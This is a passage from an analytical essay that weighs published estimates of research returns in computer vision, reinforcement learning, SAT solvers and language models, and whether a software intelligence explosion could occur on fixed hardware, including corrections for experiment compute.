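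The choice of task matters even more. For tasks such as making a simulated body walk or run, Dorner found doubling times of 5 to 24 months when the program received the exact state of the simulation, and 4 to 9 months when it received only pixels. With the same growth in researchers, the naive ratio would range from about 0.8 to 4.6.

Progress on the Atari games came in bursts. There was almost no progress in 2016. In 2017, new methods that predict a range of possible scores instead of an average led to rapid gains. The record set in 2018 still stood when Dorner wrote in 2020. Erdil and colleagues' equation for these fields allows for random variation but not for sudden jumps, so it describes this uneven progress poorly.

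Some of the gain may also come from a change in researchers' goals. Frames of a simulated game are easy to generate, and most developers cared more about the final score than about using few frames. The most ambitious projects went from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion in about five years. When researchers instead retuned Rainbow, a program from 2017, to learn from very few frames, its sample efficiency rose more than tenfold. If more researchers pursued sample efficiency over time, the trend reflects their growing interest as well as their new ideas. Dorner doubts that this distorts the trend much, because the early programs did not need many more frames than the fitted curve suggests.

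The trend also cannot last. Dorner calculates that if it continued, a program could learn one walking task from a single frame within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible. Any estimate of r from these data applies only to a period when progress was still far from such limits.

### One growth rate and a prior

Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting unique authors of papers in the OpenAlex database. The table shows the growth in authors implied by their naive ratios alongside the growth in efficiency, and includes the two other kinds of software they analyzed in the same way.

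| Field | Period | Doublings of efficiency | Doublings of authors | Naive ratio | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 13.3 | 9.2 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

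The number of authors rose almost 600-fold in a decade, or about nine doublings. The count covers only papers on deep learning, a specialty that was tiny in 2012. A broader count would presumably give a higher r.

Erdil and colleagues gave λ and β the same prior, a half-Cauchy distribution, which is highest at zero and has a long tail of large values. Half of its probability lies below 1, and 90% lies between 0.078 and 12.7. Because the two priors are identical, r has a prior median of 1 and even odds of being above the threshold. Its 90% range is 0.027 to 37.5.

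If luck played no part and progress started at the pace that growth in authors can sustain, efficiency would be multiplied by the growth factor for authors raised to the power r. In computer vision, the number of authors grew almost 600-fold, so an r of 1 would give a gain of almost 600-fold and an r of 2 would give about 340,000-fold. The actual gain was about 10,000-fold, which requires an r of 1.45. This one observation therefore shifts probability towards values of r near 1.45.

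After the update, the middle 50% of the distribution of r for computer vision runs from 1.24 to 1.60. The probability that r exceeds 1 is nearly 90% for vision, a little under 80% for reinforcement learning and about 55% for linear programming, based on rough interpolation between the published percentiles.

The observation barely constrains the individual exponents. After the update, the median β is 0.99 for vision and 1.02 for reinforcement learning, almost exactly the prior median of 1. Only the median λ moved much, to 1.41 and 1.48, because the ratio of the exponents had to fit the observation.

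This weakens Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, which uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 from newer estimates by the same method. The speed depends on the difference between the two exponents, and the size of that difference comes largely from a prior that happens to be centred on 1. Halving both exponents would leave r unchanged but lengthen the 17 months to about 32.

### Different histories behind the same average

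The medians for vision and reinforcement learning are within 5% of the naive ratio, whereas in chess the naive ratio was almost three times the fitted r. The closer agreement in vision and reinforcement learning comes largely from the prior, so it is weak evidence that the naive ratio works better in these fields.

Many different histories can produce the same average growth rate. In all four rows below, efficiency rises 10,000-fold in ten years, assuming that the number of authors rises steadily by almost 600-fold and that luck plays no part. The "sustainable pace" is the rate at which efficiency could keep growing indefinitely, which is r times the growth rate of authors.

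| λ | β | r | Starting pace, relative to the sustainable pace | Doubling time in 2012 | Doubling time in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 1 | 1.45 | 1 | 9 months | 9 months |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.3 | 5.6 months | 11.5 months |
| 0.392 | 0.476 | 0.82 | 7.2 | 2.2 months | 15 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 3 weeks | 13 months |

The third row uses the exponents from chess. If computer vision had followed them, its software efficiency would have doubled about every two months in 2012 and every 15 months by 2022, and the average doubling time would still have been nine months. A few efficiency values from known dates in between would easily distinguish this history from the one in the first row. Erdil and Besiroglu couldn't provide them because most of their programs date from the later years.

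Without such values, the choice between the rows depends on the prior for the starting pace. Erdil and colleagues set it so that steady exponential growth is the typical outcome, because they had observed this in many fields. The median starting pace is then about equal to the sustainable pace. If we leave luck aside, the prior probability that the starting pace is at least 2.3 times the sustainable pace is about 26%. The probability is about 9% for at least 7.2 times and about 4% for at least 18 times. The prior therefore favours the first row, in which the naive ratio is correct, before any data are included. They call the choice of this time scale "quite significant" when there is only one observation.

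The chess results give reason to doubt this assumption. The smooth path with Stockfish's fitted exponents started at about eight times the sustainable pace, which is unlikely under this prior. A young field with many easy improvements could well start above its sustainable pace too, and in 2012 computer vision researchers had just found a powerful new method.

But a fast start inflates the estimate less in vision than in chess, because research input grew more. Tests of Stockfish doubled a little over three times in ten years, while the number of vision authors doubled nine times. If vision had the same exponents as chess, its naive ratio would be about 1.8 times too high, compared with 2.9 times for chess. In reinforcement learning, the number of authors doubled fewer than three times in the whole period, so a fast start could account for much of the field's progress.

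With a single growth rate, Erdil and colleagues also could not test the equation as they did for chess. Even a law in which the number of authors has no effect could match that rate perfectly.

The calculation also treats the nine-month doubling time as exact. Across Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% range for that doubling time, with the same growth in authors, the naive ratio would range from about 0.5 to 3.7, a wider range than the published one for r.

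### SAT solvers and linear programming

The highest estimate in the group, 3.54 for SAT solvers, is based on the weakest data. Its 90% range starts at 1.28, while the ranges for the other three fields with an estimated r above 1 all include 1. Epoch AI's summary says that none of the four findings is statistically significant, which fits those three ranges but not the one for SAT solvers.

That range is based on a doubling time of two years, which nobody measured. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider wrote in the abstract of a 2020 study that software had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress in SAT solving. Erdil and colleagues combined this claim with the traditional two-year doubling of Moore's law. The figure is thus hardware's growth rate, applied to software based on a rough comparison. Over 21 years it implies a gain of about 1,400-fold. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that progress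 was much faster on some SAT problems and much slower on others.

Even with a fairly large error in that figure, the naive ratio would stay above 1. It would fall to 1 only if efficiency had doubled as slowly as every eight years or so. The count of authors, which rose less than sixfold in 21 years, is another possible source of error, because its label covers anyone who writes about the satisfiability problem, including theorists who never build a solver. If the number of people improving solvers grew faster than this count, r is lower than estimated.

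Linear programming has a much better measure of progress. Koch and colleagues ran new solvers on old computers and old solvers on new computers. Over about twenty years, computers became about 20 times faster and the software for linear programs became about nine times more efficient. For harder problems, in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers, the software became about 50 times more efficient. Erdil and colleagues used only the ninefold gain. With the same count of authors, the 50-fold gain would raise the naive ratio from 1.5 to 2.7.

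The median for linear programming, 1.08, is well below its naive ratio of 1.51, whereas in vision the two are almost identical. In linear programming, the number of authors doubled only twice and efficiency only three times, so luck or a fast start could explain much more of the progress than in vision. The prior therefore has more influence and keeps the median close to 1.

The four fields are not a random sample of software, because researchers tend to measure progress where there has been some. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey by Sherry and Thompson, based on 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers, in which around half of all algorithm families had improved little or not at all. Where research continued on those problems, r must have been close to zero. The four medians are therefore probably too high for software in general, though AI research has clearly made progress.

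### The 2025 re-estimates

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill repeated the calculation for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models. Their central estimates for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning are lower than in the earlier calculation.

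| Field | 2024 range | 2025 range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82–2.42 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46–3.67 | 0.38–2.71 |

Both ends of the computer vision range fell by 11% to 13%. If the median fell by a similar proportion, it is now about 1.26. The reinforcement learning range fell more, especially at the upper end, which suggests a median a little above 1.2.

Ho and Whitfill kept the statistical method and the OpenAlex labels, and again had only one growth rate for each field. The change most likely comes from the count of research input. They describe it as the number of papers, whereas the earlier study counted unique authors. Chan and colleagues describe the new count as unique authors too, so the measure may not have changed. The number of papers would grow faster than the number of authors if each researcher published more over time, and a newer version of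 the database could also give different totals. To lower r by this much in vision, research input would need to have grown by about 0.73 log points a year instead of 0.64.

That difference is small for such a loosely defined quantity, but it moves the median about 40% of the way from 1.44 to the threshold. The new estimates also don't independently support the old ones, because both use the same equation, prior and labels.

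Ho and Whitfill doubt their own estimates of the individual exponents. They call a λ above 1 unrealistic and attribute it to the lack of data, but hope that the ratio is still reasonably accurate. That hope is better founded for vision, where input grew so much, than for reinforcement learning. They also note that the evidence for the assumption of constant progress is weak.

### Savings of the wrong kind

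Neither estimate measures reductions in the compute needed to run AI systems, so even a perfect estimate of r in these two fields would not settle whether software progress accelerates on fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how similar the returns to research are for training AI systems and for running them.

For vision, growth accelerates if r exceeds 1/φ, where the correction φ is the number of times the AI workforce doubles for each doubling of training efficiency. With the median r of 1.44, φ must be at least about 0.7, and with the revised median of about 1.26, it must be at least about 0.8. Both values lie within the range of 0.5 to 1 that Forethought inferred from cheaper running costs alone, so on that basis vision could fall on either side of the threshold. It is more likely to be above the threshold if more capable systems also count as a larger workforce.

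In reinforcement learning, savings in frames can differ greatly from savings in compute. Almost all of the improvements that Dorner recorded came from methods that can learn from the same frame several times. In an extreme case, researchers retuned Rainbow to learn more than ten times as much from each frame, partly by updating the network more often, and one version needed 32 times as much computing per frame. If the saving in frames was exactly tenfold, total training compute roughly tripled. Most of the other improvements needed far less extra computing, and the versions of DQN that dominate the Atari results all used networks of the same size. Some of the 11-month doubling was therefore probably a saving in compute as well, but Dorner's data do not show how much.

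Needing fewer trials is valuable when each trial is slow or expensive, as with a robot that learns in the real world. But data efficiency and compute efficiency need not improve together. In vision, compute efficiency improved quickly, while any improvement in data efficiency was too small or too uncertain to detect.

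## Language models: newer estimates and the dispute over how fast efficiency improves

Developers would most likely use language models to automate AI research, so an estimate for language models matters more than one for chess or vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025) calculated r = 1.89 for language models, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold.

Ho and Whitfill counted papers that OpenAlex labels with both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". If the median is close to the naive ratio, as it was for vision, the number of papers grew by 0.5 to 0.6 log points a year. They also measured input using data from OpenAI, whose staff grew by 0.85 log points a year after late 2022 and whose spending on computing grew by 1.3. With two thirds of the weight on computing, research input grew by 1.15. Efficiency grew by about 1.1, which makes r about 0.96, half the figure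 from papers. Nearly all of the difference comes from the faster growth in measured input, before any correction for a fixed supply of experiment compute.

### Forethought's route from 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought has published two estimates, both based mainly on the vision figure of 1.4. In March 2025, it put the current r at roughly 1 to 4. It allowed up to a doubling for improvements on top of those in training, such as fine-tuning and running models faster, and up to another doubling for new capabilities. As a rough check, it compared the median improvement across many families of algorithms, 28% a year, with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. That gives an r of about 4, but few programmers or graduates work on improving algorithms, and Forethought puts little trust in the figure. With hardware held fixed, Forethought lowered its range to about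 0.5 to 2.

In August 2025, Forethought set out the adjustments one by one.

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision estimate | – | 1.4 | Growth in efficiency and in authors, with a prior |
| Better training also makes systems more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity, weighed by judgement |
| Improvements after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
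| Slower growth in experiment compute | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measured doubling times in vision |
| Returns fall as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 | An assumed ceiling and an assumed rate of decline |

Only the capability and hardware-scale adjustments use measurements, and both need a lot of interpretation. The capability factor of 2 is a compromise between 1.7 and 2.5. If the other steps are unchanged, the lower figure gives a final r of 1.02 and the higher gives 1.5.

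The adjustment for hardware scale rests on the plausible idea that bigger computers let researchers look for easy improvements at scales nobody had tried before, which would end if hardware were fixed. Forethought measures this effect by the gap between the nine-month and 16-month doubling times for vision. But chance alone may explain that gap, so the ratio of 9/16 may have little to do with hardware. Without the adjustment, the final r would be 2.1.

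Some data exist on individual techniques for improving models after the main training run. These techniques often improve performance on particular tasks as much as using more than five times the training compute would. But the data don't cover how quickly such techniques accumulate or how much research each one took. Without the adjustment for these improvements, the final r would fall to 0.83. The reduction in the last step assumes that software is 10 orders of magnitude from its limits and will use up three of them by 2030. If AI automates research before then, the reduction should be smaller.

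Forethought's median estimate is 1.2. Its uncertainty range, 0.4 to 3.6, comes from dividing and multiplying that median by three, and the factor of three is itself a judgement. A little under 60% of the distribution lies above 1.

An appendix estimates r from savings in running costs alone, leaving out gains in capability. It first lowers r from 1.4 to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency may bring a smaller saving in running costs. It then raises r to between 1 and 2 to allow for techniques such as distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Forethought concludes that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. However, this estimate omits the three downward adjustments for experiment compute, hardware scale and falling returns. Applying them in the same proportions would reduce r to between 0.3 and 0.6. Forethought's case for acceleration therefore depends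 heavily on the value it gives to more capable systems.

### Estimates from training compute

For language models, the growth rate of efficiency has been estimated directly instead of borrowed from vision. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study by Ho and others whose possible biases Whitfill examined, fitted an equation to published results. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the study covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving every 8.4 months means that efficiency grew by 0.99 log points a year, or about 2.7-fold.

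The equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. In a later review of such estimates for Epoch AI, one of the study's authors calls this assumption clearly false and accepts that Whitfill's criticism could be devastating. With updated data, the study's 95% range for the annual gain is 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

Other estimates are higher. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives the 4.5-month doubling time, implies a sixfold gain each year. Its ranges for different families of models together run from twofold to 50-fold. Two other methods in the paper give central estimates of 10-fold and 20-fold.

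Estimates differ partly because researchers have few models to compare. The simplest method is to find models with similar capabilities and measure how quickly the compute needed to train them fell. Epoch AI's review gives an example of how badly this can go wrong. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month for a year, the annual gain would be more than 200 million-fold.

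The review's own best guess is a tenfold gain each year once all training is included, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, moving from threefold to tenfold a year roughly doubles r. The higher rate may apply only to recent years. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off gain on some tests equivalent to about ten times as much pretraining compute. They also need more compute to run, so the same computers can support fewer of them.

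### Gains that depend on the size of the training run

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the transformer, the network design behind almost all language models since 2017, cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold. That reduction was about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress. The paper warned that the estimate could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more computing productively.

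*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested that possibility by training small transformers alongside LSTMs, the older type of network they replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The saving grew with the size of the training run because the transformer's performance improved faster than the LSTM's as compute increased.

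The paper then extrapolated these results to training runs typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers saves a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text saves another factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. All the other changes together save only a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 study. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930-fold, but the part that does not depend on scale was again about 2.6.

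A factor of 2.6 over eleven years is only 0.09 log points a year, or one doubling every eight years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses this as one of its four estimates of efficiency growth. The estimate is probably too low for a company with a large, fixed stock of computers. If such a company had 2023's computers but only LSTMs, discovering the transformer would raise its efficiency by the full factor of 352, even if it never bought another chip. Holding hardware fixed removes only the part of past efficiency growth that came from using the same discoveries in ever larger training runs.

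For a fixed stock of computers, the total gain at a given scale is a better comparison. The paper estimates that the gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 20-fold for very small training runs, or 0.27 log points a year. At the 2023 scale, the 3,360-fold gain is equivalent to 0.74 log points a year. The second rate better fits a leading laboratory, provided its researchers could have made the same discoveries without a growing stock of computers.

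That condition may not hold, because some ideas look useless in small experiments and help only in large ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports tests on a reduced version of GPT-2, in which three techniques that work at any scale together gave a 3.5-fold saving. Josephson estimates from other studies that the transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold saving, but only in large training runs. The team tested only one size of model, so its division of techniques into those that work at any scale and those that need a large one rests partly on those other studies.

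Josephson also discusses the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Developers with limited hardware can therefore make large gains, although DeepSeek's most helpful techniques work best at large scale. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer developers can afford the largest training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses hundreds of advanced chips. A fixed but large stock of computers would still allow such experiments, so this reply weakens the case that fixed hardware would strictly limit software progress.

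The 352-fold figure is uncertain. It is extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude from experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap. Epoch AI adds in its review that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains depend on scale. The experiments also leave out better data and improvements made after the main training run.

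If the extrapolation is roughly right, two discoveries account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which makes r harder still to estimate. The average growth rate then mostly reflects when researchers happened to make them, and two discoveries provide very little evidence about whether the next one will be harder to find.

The choice of baseline can also make efficiency appear to grow when the algorithm has not improved. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a mixture-of-experts model, a transformer that uses only part of its network for each piece of text. If developers train this same design with more computing every year, its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Only the comparison with the transformer reflects what new research added, which is nothing in this example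 because the design stays the same.

### Estimates from prices

Inference efficiency is easier to estimate from prices than from training records. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running a model on a test by multiplying the amount of text the model read and wrote by the lowest available price. The price per word alone would miss part of the cost of reasoning models, which write much more. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025.

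The inference figure of 1.17 log points a year on GPQA Diamond, or 3.22-fold (90% range 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold), comes from these data. To isolate software, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, where competition should keep profit margins low, and adjusted for hardware prices falling about 1.3-fold a year.

Even this figure may include more than better software. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, or by distilling a large one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut running costs tenfold. On fixed hardware, the extra training would take computers away from other work, which would offset part of the saving.

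The estimate also varies greatly with the level of performance. Before adjusting for hardware, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. An average across bands may not apply to research, which probably needs systems that score near the top.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading model on a test rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. A laboratory that always used the newest model would therefore have run fewer copies each year on the same computers. The falling price of older capabilities would have given it more automated researchers only if those capabilities were good enough for the research.

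A newer figure is much higher. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, or 2.6 log points. Better software is only one possible cause, because costs also fall when chips improve, when providers accept lower margins and when developers spend more on training to make models cheaper to run. If software accounted for half to two thirds of the decline, roughly its share in Gundlach and colleagues' data, it would contribute 1.3 to 1.7 log points a year.

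### When better data count as better algorithms

Suppose a laboratory trains the same network twice with the same amount of compute, first on unsorted web pages and then on carefully chosen text, and the second model scores higher. Most estimates of efficiency would count the whole difference as software progress, because their equations include the amount of data but not its quality.

The highest estimates imply a tenfold gain each year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 nearly a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two models' designs are too similar to explain a gain that large, but better training data may help explain it. Epoch AI's review suggests that much of the gain came from filtering text, choosing a better mixture of sources and using text written by other models.

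The few direct comparisons leave the size of the effect unclear. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in one large study most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while the study's own new dataset reportedly gave a tenfold gain. Epoch AI notes that some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude models trained on other models' output.

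Distillation can exaggerate the gain further. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the BERT language model with 3% of the training compute. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A company with fixed hardware could use distillation to make more copies of an existing ability, but it would still need another way to train a better model to distill.

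Better data can also make estimates of r too high because the denominator, growth in research input, may be understated. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, much of it on outside experts and suppliers who do not appear in laboratory staff counts. If this spending grew faster than staff, research input grew faster than the head count. Some of the improvement may also come from training data that closely resembles the tests, which raises a model's scores more than its ability to do research.

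Progress through data could still continue on fixed hardware, because AI systems doing the research could write training exercises, check answers and select text themselves. Epoch AI thinks better training environments alone might sustain a software explosion, but regards this as an open question. If so, data work belongs in both the numerator and the denominator, but it is hard to measure how much of it people did in the past.

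### Staff growth and the choice of numerator

Staff across the leading laboratories grew by about 0.88 log points a year, close to OpenAI's rate. The table uses the staff growth figure from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 0.86, in every row and changes only the measure of efficiency. With this staff growth as the denominator, the naive ratio exceeds 1 if efficiency improves more than 2.4-fold a year.

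| Measure of efficiency | Log points a year | r | r across the published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 0.10 | – |
| All changes, very small training runs, 2012–2023 | 0.27 | 0.32 | – |
| All changes, at the 2023 scale, 2012–2023 | 0.74 | 0.86 | – |
| Pretraining compute, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Inference prices after removing hardware, 2024–2025 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 0.5–2.2 |
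| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.85 | 2.1 | 0.8–4.5 |
| Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 2.30 | 2.7 | 0.8–4.5 |

The central values run from 0.10 to 2.7, and every published range includes 1. Only the row for inference prices can be compared directly with the threshold of 1, because the other rows measure training and need the correction φ.

The periods don't match either. Four of the rows cover 2012 to 2023, but the staff figures mostly cover the boom after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If research effort grew by only 0.6 log points a year over the longer period, the pretraining figure would give an r of 1.65 instead of 1.15. A matching series would be hard to build because several of the laboratories did not exist in 2012.

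A different denominator can change r just as much. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Dividing by that figure would make every r in the table about four times as high. Adding experiment compute to laboratory staff raises the denominator to 1.15, which lowers r to 0.86 for pretraining and 1.02 for inference.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* bases its central r of 1.07 on a pooled growth rate, with half the weight on inference prices and a sixth each on pretraining compute, computer vision and the changes that don't depend on scale. Replacing the 0.09 for scale-independent changes with the 0.74 for all changes at the 2023 scale would raise r to about 1.2. In the paper's simulations, an explosion occurs in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

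## Correcting for the computing power that experiments need

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computers as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for R&D in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Laboratories have been adding both researchers and computers for years, so measuring research effort by head count means crediting the researchers with all the progress. If hardware were fixed, AI could multiply the researchers but not the computers, so only the researchers' part of the past gains would carry over.

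### Dividing the credit between people and computers

The simplest correction uses the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

I = K^w · L^(1−w)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and w is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. If w is 2/3, doubling compute alone raises research input by 59%, doubling labour alone raises it by 26%, and doubling both doubles it.

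Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for OpenAI, 0.96, already combines the two inputs in this way, with w set to 2/3. Research input grew by 1.15 log points a year. Compute grew by 1.3 log points a year and contributed 0.87 of that total, while staff grew by 0.85 and contributed 0.28, or about a quarter.

If K then stays fixed and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, research input grows only as A^(1−w). Progress accelerates if

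(1−w) · r > 1

The left-hand side is the effective return to labour alone. If w is 2/3, it is a third of 0.96, or 0.32, and r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. Dividing the efficiency growth of 1.1 by staff growth alone gives 1.29, so leaving out compute raises the estimate from far below the threshold to well above it.

Dividing by three, the same correction, lowers Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from counts of papers from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63. Before the correction, only one of their three 90% ranges, the one for language models, extends above 3, and it reaches just 3.21. Dividing by three is enough if the number of papers tracks total research input. If it tracks only labour, and compute grew faster than labour, the correction should be larger. The OpenAI estimate falls fourfold, from 1.29 to 0.32.

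The correction also makes progress slow down much faster. If λ is 1 and r is 0.96, each doubling of efficiency takes 3% longer than the last when compute grows along with the AI workforce, but 63% longer when compute is fixed. A large one-off gain is still possible. With compute fixed, the 900-fold increase in research labour that Forethought expects from full automation would make progress almost ten times as fast at first. Progress would return to its old pace once efficiency had risen 25-fold, which would take about 14 months instead of the nearly three years needed at the old pace.

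The weight on compute, w, is set at 2/3 based on compute's share of research spending. A company that minimises its costs in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to that input's weight, and Ho and Whitfill put compute's share between 0.59 and 0.75. As w rises across that range, the effective return falls from 0.40 to 0.23. The return would exceed 1 only if w were below about 0.16.

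However, spending may be a poor guide to w. Laboratories may buy chips they expect to need later for customers or for AI researchers. They may also be unable to hire and train people as fast as they want. Either would make compute's share of the budget larger than its contribution to research.

### Other estimates of the split

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated the weights from research results instead of budgets. For 136 computer vision models, they compared each one's improvement over earlier models with the computing power it used and the human capital of its authors. To measure human capital, they trained a neural network on the authors' track records to predict papers' citations and the prestige of their journals.

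A 1% increase in computing was associated with a 0.15% to 0.18% increase in the rate of progress, and a 1% increase in human capital with a 0.28% to 0.30% increase. Compute accounts for a little over a third of the combined effect, or 29% to 44% when the two vision tasks are taken separately. With w at 0.35, the OpenAI growth rates give an effective return of 0.71, which is more than twice the figure based on spending but still below 1.

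The study measures progress by accuracy, so training a larger network counts as an advance even if it contains no new idea. This probably exaggerates how much compute contributes to finding better software. However, the study counts only the compute behind each published model and leaves out failed experiments. The two exponents add up to only about 0.45, so doubling both inputs raises the rate of progress by about 37%. That is much closer to the strong diminishing returns economists usually find than to the λ of 1.4 in the 17-month calculation.

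The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried a similar split for language models, based on a guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute would make progress about 2.5 times more slowly. That implies a w of 0.4. Greenblatt assumed that each year compute grew fourfold, labour grew 1.6-fold after a deduction for duplicated work, and efficiency grew between threefold and fourfold.

Greenblatt's first calculation from these numbers contained an error. The corrected version gives an r of 1.5 and an effective return of 0.9 if efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year. If efficiency grows fourfold, the effective return is 0.99. The effective return of 0.9 falls to 0.72 if researchers with a tenth of the compute would be three times slower instead of 2.5 times.

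| Split | Weight on compute | r for both inputs | Effective return to labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending shares, OpenAI growth rates | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Vision weights from Besiroglu and colleagues, OpenAI growth rates | 0.35 | 1.09 | 0.71 |
| Greenblatt, efficiency growing 3.5-fold a year | 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Greenblatt, efficiency growing fourfold a year | 0.40 | 1.66 | 0.99 |

All four values are below 1, but not by enough to settle the question. Forethought believes that a doubling of efficiency adds more than a doubling of useful labour. If it adds two doublings, the first row rises to 0.64 and the other three rise above the threshold, to 1.4 or more. The values also depend on the estimate of efficiency growth. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, the first row would be 0.67 before any allowance for capability.

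Many published estimates include a much weaker correction or none. Forethought multiplies its r by only 0.75 to account for experiment compute. A factor of 1/3 would lower its r to about 0.75, or about 0.25 after the final deduction for approaching limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experiment compute for future research, so its central r of 1.07 includes no correction.

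### A ceiling on what labour can do

Under Cobb–Douglas, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Many people doubt this, because at some point a researcher has to run the experiment. A more general formula lets the inputs be harder or easier to exchange:

I = (w·K^ρ + (1−w)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In the constant-elasticity version, the parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). The function becomes Cobb–Douglas as ρ approaches 0 and σ approaches 1. Labour can easily replace compute if ρ is positive, but each input is a bottleneck for the other if ρ is negative. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, so with K fixed, research input can never exceed w^(1/ρ) times its starting value (with K and L both starting at 1).

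Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), uses this formula to calculate how much unlimited AI labour could speed up progress on today's computers. The equal-weights column below follows the note. The last column uses the weight that Ho and Whitfill based on spending.

| ρ | σ | Greatest speed-up, equal weights | Greatest speed-up, two thirds of the weight on compute |
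|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 3 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 8 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

These figures apply if λ is 1, meaning the pace of progress is proportional to research input. If λ is 0.6, the 6-fold ceiling falls to about 3 and the 32-fold ceiling to 8.

Even a high ceiling can slow progress early on. With equal weights, 900 times as much labour would make progress 30 times as fast if ρ is 0, 10 times as fast if it is −0.2, and about 5 times as fast if it is −0.4. With 100,000 times as much labour, progress would be about 316 times as fast if ρ is 0 and about 20 times as fast if it is −0.2.

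Once research input approaches its ceiling, further gains in efficiency no longer increase it, but improvements keep getting harder to find. Growth then slows for any positive β, however high r is. If β were negative, improvements would get easier to find, and a constant team of human researchers could already produce an explosion. If σ is above 1, labour eventually outweighs compute and the original threshold of r = 1 applies again.

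### Evidence from manufacturing

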